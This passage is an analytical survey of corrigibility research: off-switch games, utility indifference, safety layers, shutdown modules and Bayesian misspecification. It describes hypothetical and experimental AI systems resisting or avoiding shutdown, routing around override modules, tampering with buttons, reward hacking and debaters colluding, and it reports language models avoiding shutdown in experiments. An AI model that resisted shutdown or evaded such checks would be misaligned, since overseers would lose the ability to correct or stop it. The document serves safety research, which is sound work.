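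This reasoning doesn't apply to every wrong goal. Arbital lists exceptions, such as a machine whose preferred outcome happens to be the one people would choose, or one that would lose more by fighting people than by accepting a slightly different outcome. A small error may therefore leave the machine cooperative. But the second exception depends on people being able to resist strongly enough to make fighting the worse option for the machine, and that becomes less likely as the machine becomes more capable.

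Loosemore hoped that a machine aware of its own fallibility would listen to people, but self-doubt could instead make it less willing to learn from them. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent is certain it will update on the information correctly. An advanced system would realise that its updating might go wrong, as any physical process can, and Neth argues that such a system can sometimes be right to refuse free information. Neth's argument doesn't establish how often this would happen.

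### Whether it can happen and how often

Scott Alexander, who published the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, thought their disagreement came down to whether the AI could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model" of what people want. Carey's game shows that this is possible in principle, since a system can plan perfectly, update correctly on every order and still never find its mistake. Russell is right that the paperclip example needs a prior that rules out the truth, but a sign error does the same damage with a good prior. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors may agree. An adviser on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* commented that, as far as he knew, they had never believed their result would survive the errors Carey introduced.

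Carey's toy model can't show how likely such errors are, because he chose the numbers. With his payoffs, the owner can expect a loss only if more than about 5.9 per cent of robots have the sign error. If the owner who loves the wall had lost 5 from demolition instead of 50, she could have expected a gain of 1.2 even with his error rate of 10 per cent. Carey's argument that designers will need shortcuts makes it very plausible that a complex system will contain some mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of them would make the system ignore people.

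The game also leaves out testing. When an owner wants a bigger room, the faulty robot does what a correct one would do, so trials with such owners would not reveal the fault. But a single trial in a mock house with someone who orders repainting would expose it. The sign error can do harm only if it remains uncorrected until a decision that can't be undone, which happens in Carey's game because the first decision is the only one.

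Carey's game also gives the system perfect planning and a faulty formula without explaining how it became capable, whereas Loosemore asked whether a system with such a fault could ever have learned to plan that well. The whole argument concerns machines that explicitly calculate expected utilities. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a calculation.

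## The view that the objection applies to nearly every alignment approach

A sign error could ruin even a system that doesn't use utility uncertainty. Someone who accepts every step of Carey's game can therefore reply that he found a problem with software in general, which shouldn't count against one design in particular. This reply appears in the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post for which Rachel Freedman did most of the work. A colleague who advised her wrote that misspecification is a real problem, but that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly". He added that some methods are more fragile than others, and that Carey's result hadn't led people to give up on assistance games.

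Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that no safety technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because all of them depend on people who make coding mistakes and on devices that break. Another researcher in the discussion, who had compared assistance games with ordinary reward learning, saw no difference between them regarding shutdown, since the best policy under either would tend to avoid it.

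But even if a mistake could defeat nearly every alignment approach, some approaches may withstand much bigger mistakes than others, just as some bridges do. Approaches may also differ in whether anyone would notice the mistake and whether people could still correct it after noticing it.

### The off-switch game without a bug

Freedman's post shows how easily the off-switch result changes even when the machine contains no error. The machine's prior and its model of the human stay correct, and only the rules of the game change. The machine can now skip a round and stay on, and it can choose whether to comply when the human tells it to shut down.

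Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the machine has two possible actions. One loses the human 1 each time and the other gains her 1, but the machine doesn't know this. It proposes the bad action, and she tells it to shut down. The machine correctly concludes that this action is worth zero or less. In a one-round game, it would then switch itself off. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action, which could gain her up to 99, so it ignores her instruction even though it has no mistaken beliefs.

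The post suggests a simple repair: give the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the machine to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational human will say "wait" if the machine could do something better. If she says "shut down" instead, the machine learns that nothing else it could do is worthwhile, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

The repair depends on the human choosing the right answer. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the second action being worth 1 or −1, and correctly estimates that when she ought to say "wait", she says "shut down" one time in ten. After hearing "shut down", it lowers the probability that the second action is good from 0.5 to about 0.09. But it loses nothing by proposing that action, because she can refuse it, and there is still a 9 per cent chance of gaining 99, so the machine stays on to ask.

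Freedman expects people to make more mistakes as plans get longer, because plans with many branches are hard to judge, and suggests asking them only about small, simple steps. However, this takes a lot of their time. A household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion is almost useless, so a machine that takes the nuisance into account will sometimes act without asking. A commenter also doubted that people can judge small steps safely. If a machine showed someone a message to be sent over the internet one bit at a time, that person could approve every bit without knowing what the message would do.

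These failures are fairly mild. The machines in the post typically pause or wait for more information, and they are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. The post suggests that corrigibility may "fail gracefully", but this depends on the machine having drawn the right conclusion from the rejection. Carey's faulty robot does something much worse than delay its shutdown. It carries out exactly the plan its owner rejected, because its formula gives it no reason to take her seriously.

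### Six other approaches

The table compares utility uncertainty with six other approaches. Each row gives one error that would defeat the approach. The boat race is a real case, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Approach | What has to be right | An error that defeats it | Would anyone notice? | Could people still fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed written objective | The formula has to rank every outcome correctly | A boat-racing program earns points for hitting targets on the course, so it circles and hits the same ones again | Yes, if anyone watches the boat | Yes in a game, but a very capable system would have a reason to protect its formula |
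| Reward learned from human feedback | Raters have to recognise good work, and the program has to interpret their choices correctly | An AI therapist learns to value the early exercises in a treatment and never moves on | Slowly, because each session looks sensible | Yes, by retraining, though a similar error may follow |
| Training on written principles | The model that grades answers has to understand the principles as their writers did | It takes "respect the patient's wishes" to mean the wishes of whoever is typing, who may be a relative | A person reading sample answers might, but a grader with the same misunderstanding would not | Yes, by rewording the principle and retraining |
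| Debate between AI systems | A human judge has to find the true side more convincing | Both debaters keep quiet about the same fact | Probably not the judge, who relies on the debaters | Only if someone finds the fact another way |
| Imitation of people | The examples have to show what good work looks like | A system copies doses from nurses' notes, but a pharmacist used to correct the doses afterwards | Yes, if the pharmacist still checks | Yes, with corrected examples |
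| Hard-coded shutdown command | The command has to reach every running copy, and the system must not interfere with it | The command stops the main program but leaves a copy running on another server | Yes, in a drill | Yes, unless the system hides its copies |
| Utility uncertainty | The prior, the human model and the reward formula all have to allow for the truth | A plus sign replaces a minus | Only if a test includes the right kind of person | Not if the system no longer treats objections as evidence |

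All seven approaches can fail because of a single mistake. Under most of them, though, people can correct the mistake as long as the system doesn't resist. A very capable system with a goal of its own might resist under any of them, and then the differences in the last column would largely disappear.

### How small the error can be

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an error that affects both written objectives and learned rewards. Designers often reward a machine for progress toward a goal because it then learns faster. The reward function then treats a means as though it were partly an end. The boat race is a well-known example.

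Their model has three states. The machine spends most of its time in a state where it gains and loses nothing. Occasionally it moves to an intermediate state, where people lose 1 for every round it stays. It can then reach the goal, which is worth a large amount, and afterwards it starts again.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the machine has a 1% chance of leaving the starting state in each round. If it does the job properly, it gains an average of 99 every 102 rounds, or about 0.97 a round. Now suppose the designer's reward function gives 5 points for each round in the intermediate state, instead of taking 1 away. Doing the job properly would score about 1.03 a round, but staying in the intermediate state scores 5, so the machine stays there permanently. People then lose 1 a round, the worst average possible in this model. With these figures, any reward above about 1 point for the intermediate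 state has the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough. An error of 2 points is small compared with a goal worth 100, but large compared with the 0.97 points a round that the machine can achieve. The size of the error in Russell's example, a goal that is 0.1 per cent off, therefore depends on what the percentage is measured against. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and they leave a more general version to future work.

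Learning the reward from people doesn't remove this error, because people choose with the future in mind. Someone who compares two short clips of a machine at work may prefer the clip that ends closer to the goal. A common learning method assumes the person is judging only what happened during the clip, so it rewards being close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show that, under a simple model of how people choose, this method can reward good prospects instead of good results even with unlimited data. Something similar happened in earlier research on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

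Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then make the exercises longer. An AI that learned its reward from transcripts of their sessions might value the short exercises for their own sake. It would also have a reason not to cure patients, since cured patients stop coming. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider who noticed this would fix it, but the AI might then start pursuing another intermediate step. Correcting each fault as it appears works only if every fault shows up before it does serious harm.

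### When AI systems help with the training

In training on written principles, an AI grades answers in place of human raters or alongside them. Dung and Mai report that this works even when the grader and the model being trained are built from the same starting model. But two models with a common origin are likely to misunderstand a principle in the same way. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that the method works when the grader is substantially weaker than the model it grades. If capability jumps from one generation to the next, the older model may be unable to check the newer one.

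Debate is meant to help with that problem, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors and the judge only has to compare their arguments. It relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. Mathematical results support this under idealised assumptions, even for an honest debater facing a much stronger opponent. Dung and Mai still expect that at some level of capability a human judge won't be able to follow the argument, and they compare this to gorillas judging a debate between people. The two debaters might also collude, and the judge would have little chance of finding out.

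People can also train a system more capable than themselves on their own imperfect answers. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which the system did better than its teachers, though not on every task. The improvement was larger when the training encouraged the system to favour its own predictions. This helps when the teachers are wrong, but it could also lead the system to keep its own mistakes despite their corrections, much as Carey's robot dismisses an order to repaint.

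Dung and Mai compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail, such as systems pretending to be aligned or a sudden jump in capability. Human feedback, AI feedback and training on weaker teachers' answers failed under almost all the same conditions. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, avoided most of these failures. But it would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Dung and Mai describe their comparison as exploratory, and it doesn't include utility uncertainty. Still, it suggests that some techniques can need far fewer things to go right than others.

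### Why sharing the weakness matters more for a safeguard

Critics can accept that every approach is vulnerable to bugs and still argue that bugs are a particular problem for utility uncertainty. According to Arbital's entry on corrigibility, a corrigible agent lets people correct "our mistakes in building it". Utility uncertainty was supposed to give the machine a reason to allow this. A person uses the off switch because something unforeseen has gone wrong, such as a bug in the machine's prior. If that bug also removes the machine's reason to stop, the safeguard has failed in one of the cases it was meant for.

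Dung and Mai use a calculation to show how much this matters. Suppose developers have ten safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If a single fault causes all ten to fail, the chance is still one in ten. So the fact that a bug would defeat the other approaches too is little comfort, because it means they can't be relied on to back each other up.

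One commenter on Freedman's post thinks the problem is more fundamental than individual bugs. An assistance game gives people what the commenter calls a single level of corrigibility, meaning they can correct the machine's beliefs about what they want but not how it forms those beliefs. The commenter wants people to be able to correct the machine at every level, and doubts that repairing the assistance game will make that possible. If Bayesian reasoning is itself the problem, uncertainty about values might even be counterproductive in the long run.

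Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never claimed that their result covered the errors Carey describes, so defenders can fairly say they didn't oversell it. But defenders who say this also concede that the off switch is unreliable when the machine's model is wrong.

In further defence, Freedman's adviser said he wasn't convinced that strict corrigibility is attainable or desirable, since he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asks when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that things it considers 90 per cent likely turn out to be true about nine times in ten. In his view, assistance games are meant to do as well as possible for the human, while corrigibility is meant to avoid the wrong action even when the model is wrong. He thought a practical system needs some of both, and that nobody yet has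 a good theory for combining them.

This position seems reasonable, although a bug can also destroy the calibration it relies on. Utility uncertainty can still be a large improvement on a goal that designers guess in advance. In Carey's game, a robot whose designers assumed that every owner wanted a bigger room would lose 24 on average. With utility uncertainty and his rate of sign errors, the average loss is about 1. But an owner with no robot loses nothing, so this improvement wouldn't justify using the robot.

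### Systems that only follow instructions

If the robot in Carey's game had always obeyed its owner, it would have earned 1.5 on average. That figure assumes she always gives the right order, and the robot's faulty formula would not have affected the decision. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that systems built to follow instructions safely can tolerate more error than systems that pursue long-term goals.

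Carlsmith is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange drives. They argue that a superintelligent system would then reshape the world to suit those drives, and that the result would be worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that long-term goals have to be almost exactly right if a system pursues them hard enough. He would rather developers didn't build systems whose goals have to be that exact.

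The systems he has in mind check whether each action follows their instructions, and refuse it if it doesn't. They also refuse what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. They shut down when told to, even though they will then follow no more instructions, because they don't try to maximise the number they follow over their lifetimes.

Carlsmith says that a program needs only a roughly correct concept of a cat to recognise cats in new photographs, but a much better one to produce the most cat-like image possible. In the second case, it will search for whatever scores highest, including images that score highly by mistake. He thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats, though he presents this as an intuition and not as something he has proved.

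He also imagines two AI systems that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few unusual cases. The second system is as safe as the first if those cases never come up, and even if they do, it may behave oddly without trying to take control of anything. A disaster would require the two concepts to differ in a dangerous way in a situation that actually occurs.

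The strength of this argument depends on how the system chooses among its plans. Suppose it has 1,000 possible plans, 100 of them harmful, and its check approves all 900 harmless plans and, by mistake, one harmful one. If the system picks an approved plan at random, it will choose the harmful one about once in 900 tries. But if it is instructed to make as much money as possible, and the harmful plan is the most profitable, the same error will lead it to choose that plan every time.

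Carlsmith recognises this problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A system that isn't allowed to take one route to power will look for another that the rules don't cover. He concedes that people will want some systems to spend years pursuing results such as making money, so developers can't avoid the problem altogether. They can reduce it by limiting what a system is able to do. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, where this is easier. He considers it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human systems with strange drives will turn down opportunities for power.

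Developers also have to decide how much weight the rules should carry. If the weight is too low, the system will break a rule whenever it stands to gain enough. If the weight is too high, the system may become useless because it avoids any action with even the slightest chance of breaking a rule. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so developers have to find the right balance.

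A hard-coded shutdown command has a similar weakness. It may take only a few lines of code, but *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that a system with goals has a reason to ignore, avoid or sabotage it. Designers can't list every way it might do this. Rewarding the system for shutting down can also go wrong. Marklund and colleagues point out that if a system earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking them.

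An instruction-following system can also fail because of one false belief. If it is convinced that a genuine shutdown order came from an intruder, it may ignore the order. Developers have a good chance of finding this error because they can send the real order in a test and see whether the system stops. A machine's conclusions about what people want are harder to check. But developers learn little from a test if the system behaves well only because it knows it is being tested, and Carlsmith is very worried about that possibility.

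His evidence that instruction-following carries over to new situations comes mostly from the chatbots available when he wrote the essay, shortly before he joined Anthropic. That evidence is weaker for systems that work unsupervised for long periods and have many more ways to cause harm. In support of his view, he says he has seen arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to disaster, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules for following instructions would make a system seize power.

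## The view that safety should depend on fewer things being right

Engineers who expect mistakes add a part that still works when the rest has failed, such as a fuse, and they keep it simple enough to check. Carey thinks AI systems should be built the same way, so that a single critical error in the system's prior or reward function can't disable the shutdown button. The button still needs some part of the system to work. He would make that part a small module that watches for the shutdown command and overrides the rest of the system, with code simple enough for people to verify rigorously.

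### A hard-coded response to the order

Carey tests this in the game with the building robot and its one-in-ten sign error. This time the robot's code shuts it down whenever the owner gives the order, instead of letting the robot decide whether to obey while it fetches its tools.

The owner can now protect herself without knowing which robot she has. If she orders repainting, a sound robot repaints, which is worth 1, while a faulty one goes for its tools, so she shuts it down and gets 0. Her average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with −1.05 when the robot could ignore her. She does better if she asks for what she wants and shuts the robot down only if it fetches its tools after she has asked for repainting. Her average is then 1.45, close to the 1.5 she would get if every robot had the correct formula.

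Carey then gives the robot a second route to its tools, on which it can't receive the order to stop. The faulty robot thinks no sensible owner would stop it, but it also knows that she occasionally gives the order by mistake. The chance of that is less than one in a hundred, but the robot rates demolition at up to 54, so avoiding even that small risk is worth something to it. It takes the second route, where the module can't stop it even though the module has no bug, and demolishes the wall even if she loves it. Her average payoff is negative again.

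### Paying the robot to accept shutdown

Designers could try to remove the reason for the detour by adding a large reward for shutting down, which makes the faulty robot willing to stop. But sound robots can earn the reward too, so they switch themselves off instead of repainting, and the owner gets 0, as if she had no robot.

A subtler method is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the designers calculate this reward for a robot that has already reached the place where the owner can stop it. If the faulty robot expects 28 from demolition, it also gets 28 for shutting down. It is then indifferent to the order, so a tiny difference in reward can decide whether it takes a detour to avoid the owner. If the detour reduces its reward by 0.1, the robot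 stays on the normal route and the owner can stop it, which again secures her 0.9. If the detour adds 0.1, perhaps because the robot can use the parts of the shutdown receiver for something else, it avoids her and the loss returns. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small reduction.

The designers could instead make the robot's reward for being shut down equal to what it would get by avoiding shutdown. The robot would then be indifferent between the two, and the theory often wouldn't determine what it does. The designers could let the owner break ties, but there would be a tie whenever the robot's actions affected the chance of shutdown, so she would end up making most of its decisions.

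Carey concludes that a safe design needs three things, even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong:

1. A small verified module can override the system's actions.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

He thinks this is quite feasible within an assistance game, but he doesn't build an example. People can check the override by reading the module's code, but they can't learn from it whether the system has a reason to avoid the module. That depends on the goals and beliefs of the rest of the system, where the mistakes may be.

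### A test of the system's own model

Milli and colleagues devised a check that lets the robot act independently only if its model fits the first ten orders. For each order, the robot works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action for someone with those preferences.

A robot whose model includes the features that matter will nearly always pass, because a single order is easy to explain. But if a booking assistant's model only multiplies price by some weight, and its owner picks the middle-priced of three hotels, no weight explains her choice. She would have picked the cheapest if she wanted to save money, or the most expensive if she liked expensive hotels. The assistant's model must be missing a feature, such as location.

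The check relies on the robot using the best-fitting preferences and ignoring its prior. Milli and colleagues found that, within their model of human error, a robot using this method also chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how often the owner makes mistakes. The fully Bayesian robot does best when all its assumptions are correct, but this error can change its actions, and it has no equally simple property to base a check on. The best-fit method can therefore be safer in practice because it needs fewer correct assumptions, even though its theoretical performance is slightly worse.

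Carey's robot with one label for two different actions still passes the check. He replies more generally that a system protected against some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it has another kind.

### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) developed utility indifference into a safety layer that designers can add to a machine with any reward function. Its example is a machine that runs a car factory and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people want no more petrol cars, they press a button, and each petrol car then reduces the machine's reward by 2. Without the layer, the machine uses some of its capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed later. In simulations where it had enough influence, people never pressed the button.

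When people press the button, the layer gives the machine a one-time reward equal to the difference between what it would have received under the old rewards and what it can receive under the new ones. With ten steps left and ten cars a step, petrol cars would have brought a reward of 200 and electric cars will bring 100, ignoring any discount for later rewards. The one-time reward is therefore 100, and the machine ends up with 200 either way. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying and switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

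Holtman proves that before the press, the machine acts exactly as if it had only the old reward function, except that it also has an incentive to keep the equipment it will need afterwards. After the press, it acts as if it had only the new one. This holds even if the old function badly misrepresents what people want, so Carey's sign error wouldn't stop the machine from accepting a correction.

The proof requires that the machine can always preserve its reward function, including the layer, and chooses to do so. In one simulation, an outsider offered the machine free petrol cars to remove the payment rule, and six cars were enough. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number needed to just over 5,000. Two further technical conditions require that neither the rewards nor the outside world depend on which reward function the machine currently has. Holtman also assumes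 that the sensors work, including the one that detects the button.

The compensating reward doesn't remove every reason to tamper with the button. The simulated machine left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced car production by 1 per cent for one step, but pressed or disabled it when doing so increased production by 1 per cent. Carey found the same weakness. Holtman responds by making tampering harder. In his design, a remote centre keeps sending the machine signed permission to continue, and if the permission stops arriving, the machine acts as if the button had been pressed. To get around this, the machine would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

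If a permission message gets lost, the machine stops, which is usually the safer mistake. But if a bug makes it accept old messages as new ones, it will carry on after people stop sending permission. So the layer can work even if the machine is wrong about what people want, but not if it is wrong about whether they are still giving permission.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what has to be true of a system and its user for shutdown to protect the user, however the system works inside. They give three conditions:

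- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the human asks, and so do any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever she can expect a worse result from letting the system continue than from stopping it.
- **Caution:** stopping the system does no harm on average.

A system that meets these conditions provably does no harm on average. Whenever stopping is better, the human asks and the system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which by the caution condition is worth zero or more. Without that condition, a system could make itself indispensable, so that the human had no reason to stop it even while it was making her worse off.

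The proof doesn't require the system to have true beliefs, but it doesn't show how to build a system that meets the conditions. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference and assistance games meet them only under strong assumptions. They propose an algorithm that pursues its task as well as it can while meeting the three conditions. Applying it directly would require the human's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for her. They acknowledge that this is unsatisfactory, since corrigibility was supposed to protect people from errors in specifying that function.

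Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it does require the system to have a correct concept of shutdown. Cutting its own power could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and if it has passed its work to other programs, it might switch itself off and leave them running. A system that wrongly believes it has complied, or that nobody gave the order, isn't obedient in the sense the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

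### Five ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five separate scores. From most to least important, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval.

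Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. Nayebi's conditions then allow weights of 43 for waiting, 22 for truthfulness and 21 for avoiding irreversible effects, with a weight between 22 and 43 for the off switch. The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for going ahead without approval, so going ahead loses it 86 points after weighting. It could gain at most 85 points by going ahead (44 on truthfulness, 21 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task), so it waits. It does so however certain it is of its plan, unlike the machine in the original off-switch game, which had no reason to wait if it was certain.

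This result covers a single round with correct scores. In practice, the assistant would have to learn the scores from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most proportional to the largest error in the learned scores across all possible situations, so a low average error isn't enough. Swapping the signs in the waiting score would create an error of 86, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

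Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only for very short-sighted assistants, which excludes one that plans a week's work. One condition compares a safety margin with the sum of all the weights. The margin for irreversible effects is always smaller than the weight on that score, which is the lowest of the four safety weights, so the condition can hold only if the assistant values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before.

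The score for keeping the off switch usable depends on the assistant's own beliefs and simulation of the world. If the assistant wrongly believes that the switch is still connected, it loses no points. The definition of "off" also includes any state that the simulation predicts after the human gives the off order, so even a disconnected switch counts as working. Designers could fix this with an independent definition of "off", but they would have to get that right too.

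Another of Nayebi's theorems supports Carey's preference for a small module. No program can determine, for every possible agent that someone has tampered with, whether the agent will ever break the safety rules. But it is feasible to check whether an agent breaks them within a limited number of steps.

### Newer proposals and doubts

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that designers can apply to any goal to make a system shut down when asked. The off-switch game, by contrast, needs a machine that already pursues what people want. The method still relies on the original goal to ensure that people know enough to ask in time and that shutting down does no harm, so an error in that goal could matter.

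The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested building agents that have no preference about how long they run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such an agent could accept shutdown even if it were certain of its goal. This would avoid the problem of uncertainty disappearing as the machine learns, but the agent would still have to recognise a shutdown order.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down and putting it in a sandbox, a restricted environment it would have to escape to press the shutdown button. An AI capable enough to escape would then switch itself off. The proposal deliberately uses an incentive like the one that spoiled Carey's large-reward variant. It assumes that the AI becomes able to escape before it becomes dangerous, and that its capabilities don't jump past that point all at once. The AI also has to pursue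 the right objective correctly, so a bug in the shutdown goal could defeat this safeguard as well.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that resistance to shutdown is as well established as these proposals suggest, and argues that the technical solutions reduce performance too much. Holtman's layer does reduce performance. Until people press the button, the machine plans as though they never will, so it may expand a petrol assembly line just before it has to stop using it.

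Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models explicitly that complying meant continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. Some of what looked like resistance may therefore have been confusion about what the order required. A confused model still fails to shut down, so developers need to test whether it understands the order as well as whether it is willing to obey.

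### Orders given by mistake

A module that always obeys will also obey orders that people give by mistake. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They also point out that a robot can improve on its owner's decisions only if it sometimes disobeys. They propose aiming in the long run for robots that can judge which orders to follow, and erring on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people.

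This answer is more convincing for Carey's module, which obeys only one order. In his game, the owner loses at most 2 from a mistaken shutdown, the value of a demolition she wanted. If the robot ignores a justified shutdown, she can lose 50. With losses of 2 and 50, she is better off with automatic obedience unless mistaken orders are more than 25 times as common as justified ones. The calculation changes when stopping is itself dangerous. A car that shuts down in the fast lane of a motorway may kill its passengers. Designers could make the module steer to the roadside first, but it would then have to recognise a safe place to stop, so it would no longer be small or easy to verify.

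They also have to decide who can give the order. Holtman points out that a machine's owners may be profiting from the behaviour that everyone else wants to stop, so emergency services might need to press the button without asking them. The module would then have to tell real emergency orders from forged ones.

Thorstad would narrow the requirement. For arguments about existential risk, he thinks a system only needs to shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. This would avoid many unnecessary shutdowns. But if designers relied on the system to recognise those circumstances, it would have no reason to stop when it wrongly believed its plan was harmless.

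## Which false beliefs evidence does not correct

A machine that wrongly believes its plan is harmless may still discover its mistake in time if the evidence it encounters can change that belief. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied when learning by Bayes' rule leads to the truth. They have found that many false beliefs fade as evidence comes in, but some survive any amount of it, and a few get stronger.

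### When learning reaches the truth

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a case in which evidence does correct a mistaken prior. If each observation has a finite number of possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, and the prior doesn't rule out the true probabilities, the posterior converges on them as independent observations accumulate. For a coin, this means the prior has to give some probability to every interval around the true chance of heads, however narrow. A prior that meets this condition but heavily favours the wrong values only delays the convergence. This result is the mathematical basis for Russell's faith in a broad prior.

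In 1948 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved more generally that someone who learns by Bayes' rule can be sure, given their own prior, that their posterior will converge on the truth. The theorem allows exceptions, but the learner's prior gives them a total probability of zero. If the real world is one of the exceptions, the learner will be just as confident but wrong. The philosopher Gordon Belot, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, thinks accepting such theorems requires a kind of arrogance.

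The exceptions become a problem when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In Freedman's 1963 example, each observation is a positive whole number drawn from a geometric distribution, whose single parameter is 1/4. The prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior settles on a parameter of 3/4. The learner becomes certain of an average that is wrong by a factor of three. Diaconis and Freedman add that, in a topological sense, most combinations of prior and truth fail in this way.

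Other statisticians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman then found a failure with priors that practising statisticians had recommended. The task was to find the centre of a symmetrical distribution of unknown shape from measurements. For some shapes with three peaks, the estimate ends up on one side of the centre about half the time and equally far to the other side the rest of the time. Taking the mean or the median of the measurements would have found the centre.

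In the whole-number case, some priors do always lead to the truth, and whatever prior a designer prefers, one of these approximates it. But a designer can't identify them just by checking that every possibility has some probability.

### When the truth is not on the list

Evidence can't raise the probability of cocoa from zero, so it only shifts the drinks robot's confidence among the drinks on its list. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much worse a hypothesis predicts the observations, on average, than the truth would.

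Suppose a guest asks for tea on 60 per cent of mornings. The robot has only two hypotheses, to which it initially gives even odds: she is a tea lover, who asks for tea 90 per cent of the time, or a coffee lover, who asks for it 20 per cent of the time. After 100 mornings and 60 requests for tea, it assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to her being a tea lover and about 90 per cent to her asking for tea tomorrow. A simple count would reveal the problem, because a tea lover would have asked about 90 times. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the robot won't detect that both fit badly unless it has a separate check, such as the one Milli and colleagues devised.

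Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior may also never settle. Suppose the guest asks for tea exactly half the time, but the robot considers only two kinds of guest, one who asks for it 30 per cent of the time and one who asks for it 70 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each request for tea multiplies the odds on the second by 7/3, and each request for something else divides them by 7/3. When either type of request leads by ten, the robot is more than 99.9 per cent sure of the corresponding hypothesis. The lead will keep changing sides by chance forever, so the robot will keep switching between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

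Exact ties like this are unusual. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), each model in a large class of well-behaved models has a single closest hypothesis. However, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the posterior needs further conditions to concentrate on that hypothesis.

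The closest hypothesis may also be more harmful than another. Closeness depends on how well a hypothesis predicts observations, so a rare observation hardly affects it. A robot might predict nearly all of a guest's orders even though none of its hypotheses allows for her almond allergy.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that Bayesian learning can fail to find the best available hypothesis even when that hypothesis is simple and has substantial prior probability. In their simplest example, the learner fits a curve to points on a graph, and the right answer is a flat line. About half the points scatter randomly around the line, and the rest all lie at the same spot on it. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the scatter is the same everywhere.

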